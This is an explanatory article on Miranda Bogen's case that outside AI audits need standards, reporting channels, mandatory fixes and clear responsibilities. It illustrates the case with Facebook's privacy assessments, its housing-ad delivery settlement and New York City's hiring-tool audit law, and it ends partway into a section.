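# Miranda Bogen's call for AI audits that change company behavior

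## What Bogen argued and where the argument comes from

In a third-party assessment of artificial intelligence, an outside organization examines an AI system or the company behind it. It may probe a chatbot for dangerous knowledge, measure a hiring tool for bias, or check whether a company has kept its own safety promises. In 2026 the idea gained support from members of Congress in both parties and from several developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organization in Washington, D.C., also favors outside assessment. But she argues that its findings may change nothing without other tools, because testers can find a problem in a model but cannot make the company fix it.

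Writers often use the terms for this work loosely. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, while an audit checks a system or company against a stated claim, standard or rule. Putting 1,000 medical questions to a chatbot and counting the dangerous answers is an evaluation. The count becomes part of an audit when a law, or the company's own promise, sets a limit and an auditor reports whether the chatbot stayed under it. A company can evaluate or audit its own products; "third-party assessment" covers both when outsiders do them. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, takes a similar definition of an audit from a recent MIT Press book and concludes, much as Bogen does, that an audit produces information and that accountability depends on whether other people understand and use it.

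### The September interview and the November headline

Bogen made the argument to The Deep View, an AI news outlet, in September 2026. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, described sudden industry support for outside checks. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body, and OpenAI had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would place outside evaluators inside the companies that develop frontier models. Bogen told the outlet that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She called third-party evaluations "a critical piece of the puzzle" and the new energy around them exciting, but said their limits had appeared repeatedly, from finance to aviation. The article quotes no specific case from either industry, so the comparison needs evidence from elsewhere.

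"Can't" could mean that outside findings never change a company's behavior by themselves, or that they don't do so reliably, especially when the fix is expensive or delays a release. A single counterexample would refute the first claim, and managers do sometimes fix a flaw because it embarrasses them or worries their customers. The second claim is more useful to test, and it fits Bogen's other remark to The Deep View that people should be realistic about what evaluations need if they are to reduce risk effectively.

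In a commentary below the article, Rubio-Licht went further than Bogen, arguing that evaluators need leverage over AI companies and that a developer whose model fails should have to make it safe or not release it. Bogen did not call for blocking release in the interview. She wants fixes to be mandatory, but a law could require them by setting a repair deadline after release or restricting certain uses. Barring release is a severe way to enforce a fix. Rubio-Licht also doubted that such a rule was close, because the Trump administration had made clear that it did not share the industry's view of the risks and Chinese developers might not cooperate.

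The phrase about audits that change company behavior comes from a headline writer. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) appeared on November 26 as a short preview of a conference the trade outlet was about to hold in Washington. The preview repeats Bogen's September quotation and adds no new one. "Audits" is also the outlet's word; in the remarks The Deep View printed, Bogen spoke of third-party assessments and evaluations. The difference matters somewhat because an audit requires a standard to check against, and Bogen's complaint is partly that there are no agreed standards.

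Bogen's panel on AI and catastrophic risk met on December 1 and included speakers from OpenAI, Comcast and the AI company Reflection AI. Keith (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*, reported for Broadband Breakfast that panelists warned that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would become faster and harder to defend against. The outlet's free coverage includes no remarks attributed specifically to Bogen, so the September interview remains the main record of the argument in her own words.

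### The four complements

According to Rubio-Licht, Bogen named four things that must accompany outside testing: measurement standards, channels for telling relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, an obligation to fix deficiencies, and a "clear allocation of responsibilities." Rubio-Licht introduced the list with "for instance", so it may be incomplete, and the article does not explain the items further. To illustrate them with an invented case, suppose a testing firm asks an unreleased model 200 times, in varying words, to write code that would break into a hospital's network. The model produces working code 24 times, or 12 percent of the time.

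**Measurement standards.** Without an agreed standard, the developer's engineers can repeat the test with 200 prompts of their own, get working code twice, and report a rate of 1 percent. Both sides may be honest. The testing firm may have rephrased each request until the model complied, while the engineers tried each request only once. The firm may also have counted code that ran only after a small correction. No document defines how hard a tester should push, what counts as working code, or what rate is too high, so the two sides argue about method, and the release date arrives before they resolve it.

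In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Bogen (2025) predicted arguments about which metrics to use and whether a company had met them. She asked what should happen when two ways of measuring the same thing give different results. Better methods help because, as Diakopoulos points out, the fewer flaws a company can find in an audit, the less room it has to dispute what the audit means. But a legislature cannot produce good methods simply by demanding them. Bogen and two colleagues acknowledge in CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. They add that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts agree little on which risks matter most.

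**Channels for reporting failed checks.** If both sides accept the 12 percent figure but the contract forbids the testing firm to discuss its work, the result goes only to the product team that ordered the test. Hospital security staff, who could have tightened their defenses, don't hear about it, and neither does any government agency. The interview refers to "external stakeholders", so a memo to the developer's own board would not be enough. The testing firm has no route for escalation, which means passing an unresolved finding to someone with more authority, such as a regulator.

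**Mandatory fixes.** The hospitals and the agency may learn of the result and still be unable to do anything about it. The developer's managers print the 12 percent in the model's documentation and release the model on schedule. Bogen described this pattern in the 2025 talk, citing audits, research and evaluations that identified an issue that was then "sort of brushed aside" while the project went ahead. Her remedy was to specify before an assessment begins what will follow from each possible conclusion. Setting the rule early makes sense because nobody yet knows whom it will hurt. After the test, a developer with a finished model has every reason to argue that 12 percent is tolerable.

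**Clear responsibilities.** A duty to fix a problem can still go unmet when it's unclear which party holds it. Suppose the law requires a repair, but a software company has built the model into a tool for network administrators. The developer's lawyers say the software company should have filtered the requests, and the software company's lawyers blame the model. The testing firm's contract ended when it delivered its report, so nobody tests again. Every party can show paperwork for the part it accepted, but the model keeps writing the code. Bogen calls an assessment that ends this way a "checkbox exercise."

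The complements depend on one another. An official who must order a repair needs a standard for telling a deficiency from a difference of opinion, and someone responsible for confirming that the repair worked. A reporting channel without a duty to act on reports relies on embarrassment, which may be enough for a developer that sells to hospitals but may have no effect on one that doesn't. Mandatory fixes also carry the risk that developers will prefer narrow tests and lenient testers, because failing a test now costs them real money. Who chooses the tester and who defines the test therefore matter more as the obligation gets stronger.

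### Scope, independence and access

As a policy analyst at Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, Bogen helped write a study of bias in the way Facebook delivers ads. She later worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta, where she was in charge of strategy for responsible AI, including efforts to measure and reduce bias in its products, according to Broadband Breakfast. She started CDT's AI Governance Lab in about 2023. In the 2025 talk, she recalled that one of the first questions people asked her there was what an audit is.

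The lab answered in January 2025 with *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report on the whole range of assessment methods. Bogen's team had looked at assessment efforts in industry, academia and government, hundreds of them by her later estimate, and found people using the same words for very different activities. "Red teaming", for example, can mean having a varied group of people probe a system to see what goes wrong, or it can mean a planned attack on one known weakness. A law that requires red teaming without saying which kind leaves the choice to the company. Bogen worried that lawmakers would pass requirements that looked meaningful, that companies would cite their red teaming as proof of care, and that nobody would be safer.

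The report distinguishes these activities along two dimensions. One is scope, which ranges from an open-ended search for problems to the measurement of a single fact.

| Scope | What the assessor does | What the result is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Searches for harms without a fixed list, as in early red teaming | Catching problems that nobody foresaw |
| Structured | Works through a framework, such as the harms that a law names or a company's stated priorities | Choosing which risks need a closer look, or judging whether a company has examined them properly |
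| Focused | Studies one harm in depth, including how people and institutions interact with the system | Understanding the harm and what would reduce it |
| Specific | Measures one precise property, often as a number or a true-or-false statement | Verifying a claim or a limit, which can then trigger action by a regulator |

Of the approaches in the table, regulators can most easily attach a penalty or a condition of sale to a specific measurement, because it yields a plain yes or no. But it finds only what its designers already knew to look for. In the 2025 talk, Bogen gave the example of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, whose bias metric allows comparison across organizations but is poorly suited to discovering new forms of discrimination. Exploratory work, by contrast, may uncover something alarming that no rule mentions, in which case nobody has a duty to respond. Bogen concluded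 that no single approach can serve every goal and that regulators need to combine several.

The other dimension is independence. The people who develop the system have low independence. A separate risk or audit team inside the company has moderate independence, as does an outside contractor who works under limits on what it may share and when. High independence describes outsiders who may have no contract with the company and may have an adversarial relationship with it. "Third-party" therefore does not mean the same thing as "independent". A testing firm that the developer pays, and whose report the developer can withhold, is a third party but only moderately independent on Bogen's scale.

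Outsiders with no ties to a company can speak without fear of retaliation, so the public has more reason to believe them, but they often cannot see enough of the system to examine it deeply. They may be unable to check the accuracy of the data a company gives them, since that would require the company's own logs. Developers' staff have the logs and the model, but they also have an interest in the result. Diakopoulos distinguishes several degrees of access. "Black-box" access lets an auditor send a model inputs and read its outputs. "White-box" access adds the model's parameters, source code and training procedures, and "outside-the-box" access adds context such as the training data. The right degree depends on the question. Having the parameters helps an auditor test whether further training would remove a model's safeguards, but may not be necessary for counting errors in a chatbot's answers.

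Law can ease the tradeoff between how much evaluators can see and how freely they can speak. It can protect whistleblowers, as Bogen mentioned, so that insiders can speak more freely. It can also provide for embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Embedded evaluators might still lose their independence. In the talk, Bogen asked what a moderately independent assessment would need for the public to trust that the company had not captured it. She suggested banning restrictions on what assessors may share, or paying them differently.

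An assessment before release can still influence a system's design, but it misses harms that appear only when real people use the product. An audit after release can detect those harms, but too late to prevent the first of them. Bogen wanted findings from both to reach the people who design the systems. She also recommended starting with a clear goal, choosing a method that fits it, using fully independent assessors where independence matters most, and giving assessors enough money and time. She pointed out that even a narrow technical test can take a while, because someone has to decide what to measure and build the data for it.

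In July 2025, Bogen addressed the assessors in *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper by CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. The paper covers AI assurance, a broad term for checking AI systems and vouching for them. It presents research findings on this emerging field and makes seven recommendations to policymakers and regulators. Its subject is directly relevant to the complements because a finding that can force a company to spend money will draw challenges to the competence of whoever produced it.

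### CDT's two papers of September 2026

On September 15, the day of the Deep View interview, CDT published two companion pieces by Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva. One surveys the proposals then circulating in the United States, from industry, state legislatures, Congress and the executive branch. The other, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, covers how to design a working system and lists eight factors that its authors consider necessary for effective assessment.

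The proposals differ in who would check AI systems. Some involve independent audits of certain uses of AI. Others would create a market of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that certify models against particular claims or requirements. A third group would use a single testing body, fully or partly independent. Other proposals would have a government body assess and approve systems before release, and some would place outside evaluators within AI companies. The systems to be checked range from simple tools with one well-defined use to complex models with many possible uses and harms.

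These designs supply the four complements very unevenly. A government body with the power to approve a release can enforce its findings, because a developer that fails the assessment cannot lawfully proceed. An IVO's certificate has force only if a law, an insurer or a customer requires one. Evaluators inside a company may have the most access but nobody to report problems to. A promise of "third-party assessment" is therefore little guide to what will happen after an adverse finding (one that points to a possible safety problem).

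In CDT's survey of proposals, Bogen and her co-authors write that outside assessment could involve fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise and perspectives than purely internal review. They also warn that a badly built system could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Their example in the companion piece is New York City's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

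A weak check can be worse than none, because a company that has passed an easy test can show the certificate to customers, legislators and perhaps a court. This protects the company from pressure that might otherwise have led it to fix the problem.

Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, is one route to that result. Broadband Breakfast reports that CDT's authors warn of it. Capture can happen without bribery. If developers choose and pay their assessors, an assessor known for severity will lose business to a milder competitor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to letting developers pick their own safety auditors. In the leading version of the IVO model, the state decides which safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organizations, which then compete to certify developers against those outcomes.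 The state can restrain assessors by withdrawing the license of one that certifies everybody, but only to the extent that it can detect the problem.

The article in AI Frontiers recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer pays for accidents with its own money, which gives it a reason to be strict that a hired auditor lacks. Insurance addresses the conflict of interest well for harms that lead to large claims for damages. It does less for a job applicant who never learns that a hiring tool wrongly rejected them, because an insurer has little reason to worry about claims that nobody brings.

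CDT also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from competitors. Most obviously, rules can do this through cost. If an annual assessment cost $5 million, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay it, while a startup might have to give up its product. Less obviously, the standards themselves can favor large developers. These companies have the most experience in testing frontier models, so legislators may ask them for advice, and a rule modeled on the practices of two or three large companies will suit those companies best. Lawmakers can exempt small developers to reduce this advantage, but they then leave some capable models unchecked. The warning about moats is therefore in tension with the call for mandatory fixes, because every duty that gives an assessment more force also makes compliance more expensive.

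### Catastrophic risk and civil rights

Another criticism in the survey, according to Broadband Breakfast's summary, is that industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may therefore miss harms to civil rights and civil liberties. For example, tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons would not reveal that it rejects qualified applicants with disabilities when used in a recruiting product.

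One response from people who put catastrophic risk first is *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way that calls for mandatory vetting to determine whether frontier models are safe to release. Sexton worries that AI in the wrong hands could be used to develop bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. He grants that such catastrophes were still theoretical in August 2026, but says that the capabilities behind them, especially in cyber, were not. He also points out that the United States has long regulated products with a broad effect on health and safety before they reach the market. The case for putting catastrophic risks first is largely that their harms can't be reversed. A court can order an employer to stop using a biased tool and compensate the people it harmed, but it can't undo an epidemic, so a check after the event is no use against the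 worst outcomes.

A political argument supports the same conclusion. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, described catastrophic risk in June 2026 as one of the only subjects of AI governance legislation to gain momentum that year. Supporters of outside assessment might reasonably accept a law limited to catastrophic risk and try to widen it later. The danger is that the first law will determine who the assessors are and what they know how to test. A profession that specializes in weapons and cyberattacks will not easily switch to testing for employment discrimination.

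The two camps could agree on the four complements. A failed bioweapons test and a failed bias test both require a standard, someone to notify, a duty to repair and a person responsible for the repair. The camps differ more over when and where to look for harm. Experts can test a frontier model for dangerous knowledge in a laboratory before release, using the model alone. Discrimination often depends on the product built around the model, the employer or agency that uses it and the people they judge with it, and much of that does not exist on release day. An assessment system that ends at release would therefore give more attention to catastrophic risk, even if its designers wanted to treat both kinds of harm equally. Bogen, who told her 2025 audience that she did not come from the traditional AI safety field, saw plenty of shared interest between the two groups. She also foresaw that an agreement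 on "auditing" could collapse at the last moment if one side discovered that the other had meant only frontier models.

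## Facebook: privacy assessments and advertising targets

Two outside checks on Facebook, whose parent company took the name Meta in 2021, had very different results. In one, an accounting firm assessed Facebook's privacy program under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and approved the program even though Facebook already knew that a political consultancy had misused data on millions of users. In the other, researchers with no official role and no access to Facebook's internal systems measured who saw its job and housing ads, and the company later changed how it delivered housing ads under a court-approved settlement.

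### Privacy assessments under the 2012 order

The FTC finalized its order in August 2012, after Facebook settled charges about its privacy practices. Black America Web's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) reports that the order required Facebook to get "affirmative express consent" from users to give third parties data that the users had not made public. Facebook also had to have an outside professional assess its privacy program every two years. The company paid the assessor and chose it, subject to an FTC official's approval. It hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

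The consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, got its data through a personality quiz on Facebook. People who took the quiz agreed to share their data, but the quiz also collected data about their friends, who had not agreed. Cambridge Analytica put the number of people affected at 30 million, and Facebook put it at 87 million. The friends could have blocked this only by finding a control deep in Facebook's settings.

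PwC's assessment for the two years ending in February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that users' information was safe. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* pointed out that Facebook already knew about the Cambridge Analytica misuse by then. The FTC published the assessment with heavy redactions, and it is unclear whether Facebook ever told PwC about the misuse.

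PwC reached this opinion partly because it judged the controls against the privacy program "set forth in Management's Assertion", which is Facebook's own description of what it does. An assessor working from such a description can check that the company runs the controls it claims to have, but need not ask whether they are the right controls or whether a setting that few people can find amounts to consent. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto did ask about consent at a hearing in 2018 and concluded that Facebook had not met the order's requirements.

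Most of Bogen's four complements concern what happens after a tester finds a problem. The FTC received the assessments and could seek penalties if Facebook broke the order, but PwC gave it no adverse finding to act on. Only the first complement, measurement standards, addresses that failure. The FTC also had information from sources other than PwC. EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*, a timeline by a privacy advocacy group, records that the agency received numerous complaints between 2012 and 2018 and never charged Facebook with a violation. The Daily Herald quoted Terrell McSweeny, then an FTC commissioner, as saying it was "a struggle" to make sure such assessments are truly independent. McSweeny wanted more resources to examine the information that goes into them.

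The FTC opened an investigation in March 2018, after the leak became public, and imposed a $5 billion penalty in July 2019. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had used deceptive disclosures and settings to share data with apps that users' friends had downloaded, and had done too little about apps that it knew were breaking its rules. PwC's next report did find failures, including in the privacy training that the order required for employees, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. It seems more likely that PwC looked harder once the leak had drawn wide public attention than that Facebook's program had become worse.

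Under a new order, the FTC (2019) required the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and not to rely primarily on management's word. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove the assessor. The assessor also meets a committee of outside directors without management present, as the legal news site JD Supra explained. The assessments continue every two years for 20 years. According to the FTC's fact sheet, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg must certify the company's compliance, which exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties. The company must also give the assessor a written privacy review of each new or modified product.

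These rules give the assessor more evidence and a clear way to escalate problems. But Facebook still selects the assessor, so the FTC has to notice if the company picks a lenient one. Facebook later hired a new firm for the job, Lexology reported in *Facebook's new FTC independent assessor revealed*.

### Who saw the job and housing ads

No one had ordered the advertising research, and the researchers had no official role when they began it. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski, Bogen and three colleagues studied how Facebook decides which users see an ad.

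A Facebook ad goes through two stages. In targeting, the advertiser chooses who may see the ad, such as all adults in North Carolina. In delivery, Facebook chooses which of those people see it, since a small budget can't reach them all. Each time there is space for an ad on a user's screen, Facebook runs an automatic auction based on how much each advertiser would pay, how likely the user is to respond, and the quality of the ad.

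Most criticism had focused on targeting, especially after ProPublica reporters showed in 2016 that they could buy housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Ali and colleagues investigated whether delivery could skew an ad's audience even when the advertiser had excluded nobody.

To isolate Facebook's part, the researchers had to rule out the advertiser's choices and the effect of competing ads. They ran each set of ads at the same time, for the same target audience, with the same budget and bidding strategy. The ads in a set therefore faced the same competition and differed only in their content and the website they linked to. The budgets had to match because budget alone affects delivery. When the researchers ran one ad with daily limits from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55 percent men at the lowest budgets to under 45 percent at the highest. This is probably because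 women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them.

Race was harder to measure because Facebook told advertisers the sex and location of an ad's viewers but not their race. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so they could infer a viewer's race from location. They also ran each housing ad on a second audience with the locations reversed, in case people in one city preferred a certain kind of home. About 10 percent of delivery went to viewers outside the chosen areas, whose race the researchers could not infer.

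The job ads covered 11 occupations, each with five different images, and all had the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, they reached audiences that were 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi driver jobs. The audiences for the housing ads differed little by sex but considerably by race, ranging from about 51 percent to more than 72 percent Black.

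These differences could have arisen because men clicked on the lumber ads early on and Facebook's software then showed them to more men. To test that explanation, the researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them about 98 percent transparent. People saw only a white square, but the file still contained the image data. When the researchers targeted all US users, the audience was about 60 percent men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45 percent men for the "female" ones. Viewers couldn't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images automatically and chosen the audience accordingly.

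The study covered only ads that the researchers bought themselves, for a little over $8,500. They did not claim that every lumber company's ads reach the same kind of audience, or that a skewed audience is always wrong or unlawful. A cosmetics ad that reaches mostly women breaks no law, but US law prohibits discrimination in ads for housing, jobs and credit.

### From the charge to the settlement

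An official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint in August 2018 about both ad targeting and delivery on Facebook, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). HUD formally charged Facebook with discrimination on March 28, 2019, six days before Ali and colleagues published the first version of their study, so the published study cannot have caused the charge. But it did supply evidence on a disputed point, because Facebook had responded to the charge by saying that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system caused discrimination.

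In the same month, Facebook settled a separate lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups. It agreed to stop housing advertisers from targeting people by traits such as race and sex. It also modified Lookalike Audience, a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audience. Neither change affected Facebook's own decisions at the delivery stage.

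Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the HUD charge, and the two sides postponed the deadline for a lawsuit while they negotiated. More than three years later, on June 21, 2022, the government sued under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, and settled the same day. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) alleged that Facebook had let advertisers target by protected traits, that its Special Ad Audience tool still relied partly on those traits, and that its delivery software steered housing ads toward some groups and away from others. Meta denied any wrongdoing.

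Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Its advertising revenue in 2021 was $114.9 billion, enough to cover the penalty about every 32 seconds, so the money can't have been much of a motive. Meta had until December 2022 to build a new delivery system for housing ads. The bigger threat was a trial, because the settlement would end and the case would go to court if the government found the system inadequate, as Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Settles Lawsuit Stemming From HUD Discrimination Complaint* reported.

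### The Variance Reduction System

Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works:

1. An advertiser labels an ad as a housing ad. Meta also looks for housing ads without the label and refuses to run them.
2. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days. Users who saw more ads in that time count for more.
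3. As the ad runs, Meta counts how many impressions go to each group. An impression is one display of the ad to one user. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles, estimates their race from their surname and zip code, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.
4. Meta compares each group's share of the impressions with its share of the eligible audience. The overall gap is the variance.
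5. Software raises or lowers the ad's bids in later auctions, so that the ad wins more often among groups that have seen too little of it and less often among groups that have seen too much. Meta then measures the variance again.

To calculate the variance, Meta adds up the differences between the two shares for all groups, ignoring plus and minus signs, and divides by two. Suppose an ad for expensive apartments has received 2,000 impressions, with these invented figures:

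| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 13% | 2 points |
| White | 55% | 68% | 13 points |
| Other | 10% | 11% | 1 point |

The differences add up to 28 points, and the variance is half of that, 14 percent, because each shifted impression reduces the gap for two groups. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to shift 14 percent of the impressions, or 280, from white and "other" users to Black and Hispanic users. If the system later brought the shares to 15, 14, 61 and 10 percent, the differences would add up to 12 points and the variance would fall to 6 percent.

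The settlement does not require every ad to stay below a limit. Instead, a certain percentage of housing ads must do so, and that percentage rose in three stages during 2023. The Justice Department (2023) gave the judge these targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which make up the vast majority:

| Trait and maximum variance | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | By December 31, 2023 |
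|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% of ads | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

Slightly lower targets applied to the wider set of ads with at least 300 impressions. The apartment ad, at 6 percent, would count toward the 10 percent target for race but not the 5 percent target.

Every four months, Meta had to report its results to the government and to an independent reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. If Guidehouse could not confirm that Meta had met the targets, Meta had to explain the likely cause and how it would fix the problem by the next report. After two failures in a row, either side could start a formal dispute. If at least 60 days of talks failed, the judge could order any remedy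 the law allows. The judge could also settle disagreements over what information Meta owed the reviewer.

The settlement thus contained all four of Bogen's complements: a numerical standard, reports to a government agency, a duty to fix failures and a named party responsible for each step. Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, showed no filing after January 2023, so neither side had asked the judge to resolve a dispute. That would be expected if Meta was meeting the targets, although it could also have missed them once and recovered without involving the judge.

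### What outside researchers found afterwards

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran the same ad twice and labeled only one copy as a housing ad, which switched the system on for that copy. Meta doesn't allow unlabeled housing ads, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20. They made 36 comparisons, half for race and half for sex.

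The system did what the settlement required. It reduced the variance by race from above 10 percent in all 18 comparisons to below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The variance by sex had less room to improve because it was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 comparisons without the system. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of ads under the system. This assumes that the system works on average, which could make it look more effective than it is. But the estimate closely matched the makeup of the users whom Meta had found from the researchers' lists, so the assumption probably didn't distort the results much.

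With the system on, an ad reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the advertiser paid 12.02 percent more for every 1,000 people reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less. The system had reduced the gap partly by showing the ad to fewer people overall, known as "leveling down". The two copies of each ad went to different sets of people so that the copies wouldn't compete with each other. Differences in competition from other advertisers may therefore have affected some of the results.

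Meta could probably have avoided this cost. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of tests, this simple method reached more people in each group than the VRS did for the same money. Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they target, but Meta already estimates it and could split the budget for them. The researchers did not offer the method as a final solution, because equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of impressions.

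The settlement allowed leveling down because its targets measured only the balance between groups. Its formula also counted impressions, not people. If the eligible audience were half men and half women, an ad that appeared once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would have a variance of zero. Because the targets counted every ad equally, Meta could meet them by correcting small ads and ignoring the biggest ones. Using data on about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19 percent of ads accounted for 78.9 percent of all impressions. They did not show that Meta ignored its biggest ads, but recommended that the reviewer check.

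Guidehouse would have had difficulty noticing such problems because it recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied, ran no test ads and received no information about costs. PwC had also relied heavily on what Facebook told it. Guidehouse could have requested any further information necessary to verify the targets, and gone to court if Meta refused, but it could not have demanded more than that. The housing case still had two advantages over the privacy assessments. Meta had to meet a standard the government had agreed to in advance, and anyone willing to buy ads could test the system from outside.

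The best evidence for Bogen's argument comes from ads that the settlement did not cover. In 2022 Roy Austin, a Meta executive, wrote that the company would also use the new method for job and credit ads, according to The Washington Times (2022). Meta did so voluntarily, with no binding targets and no outside reviewer. Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product ad under each label:

| Label on the ad | Share of Black users in the audience |
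|---|---|
| Housing, with binding targets | 43–44% |
| Job or credit, voluntary | 55–60% |
| None, system off | 60–65% |

Meta used the same basic technology in all three labeled categories, but the voluntary version's results were closer to those with no system than to those of the version the settlement required. The voluntary version's variance stayed above the 10 percent limit set for housing ads. The comparison involved only one ad and three audiences, and Meta had never promised to meet the housing targets for other ads. But a binding target is the most obvious explanation for the difference.

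### Research, litigation and the end of the settlement

Litigation deserves most of the credit for the change. In June 2022, more than three years after Ali and colleagues published their results, the Justice Department still accused Facebook of steering housing ads by race and sex. Meta agreed to build the new system only as part of settling that case. It fixed housing ads most thoroughly, even though the 2019 experiments had found striking differences by race and sex in the delivery of job ads. The binding targets covered only housing because the government had sued under the Fair Housing Act. If public evidence had been enough, job ads would probably have improved at least as much.

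Research still mattered in ways that are harder to measure. Ali and colleagues showed that restricting targeting could not solve the problem, because Facebook's own software could skew who saw an ad even when the advertiser had left the audience open to everybody. The settlement addressed ad delivery by comparing the eligible audience with the people who saw the ad. HUD had raised the issue of delivery before the study came out, but the study made the problem much harder to deny. Research also shaped the remedy from inside Meta, where Bogen co-wrote the company's paper on the VRS.

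Researchers may also have influenced what happened to Special Ad Audience. Imana and colleagues describe a separate outside audit that found the tool was still biased despite the changes Facebook had made under its 2019 settlement with civil rights groups. Meta stopped offering the tool for housing ads only when the 2022 settlement required it.

That settlement's four-year term ended on June 27, 2026, and there is no sign that the parties extended it. Meta therefore no longer has to meet the targets or pay a reviewer, and it can decide whether to keep the system running. The Fair Housing Act still applies. The government permanently gave up the claims it had in 2022, but its promise not to sue over the same practices ended with the settlement. It would need a new agreement or a court order to enforce a numerical target again. The privacy assessments, by contrast, are due to continue until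 about 2040.

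## New York City's audits of hiring software

Meta's housing settlement combined a measurement of bias with a limit on it. New York City requires a similar measurement from employers that screen applicants with software, but sets no limit. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law in the world to require bias audits of such commercial software. CDT points out that the law's scope is narrow, but that only partly explains its weak effect.

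### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect in January 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) postponed enforcement twice, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York City Delays Enforcement Date for AEDT Law*. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

Under the law, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or a promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. The law covers early screening even if a person makes the final choice. But the DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions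 based on other factors.

If a bank bases 40 percent of an applicant's grade on a software score, 30 percent on a written test and 30 percent on an interview, it needs an audit because the software score counts the most. If it weights all three equally, it does not need an audit, even for the same software and applicants. The law also does not apply when a recruiter uses software to search a résumé database or choose whom to invite to apply, because those people are not yet applicants.

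The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors, so the employer or the vendor can choose one. Only the employer is legally responsible, although most employers lease their software from a vendor and know little about how it works.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool. The summary includes the audit's date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group and the results for each group. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

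A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500 each. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to notify an applicant.

### The impact ratio

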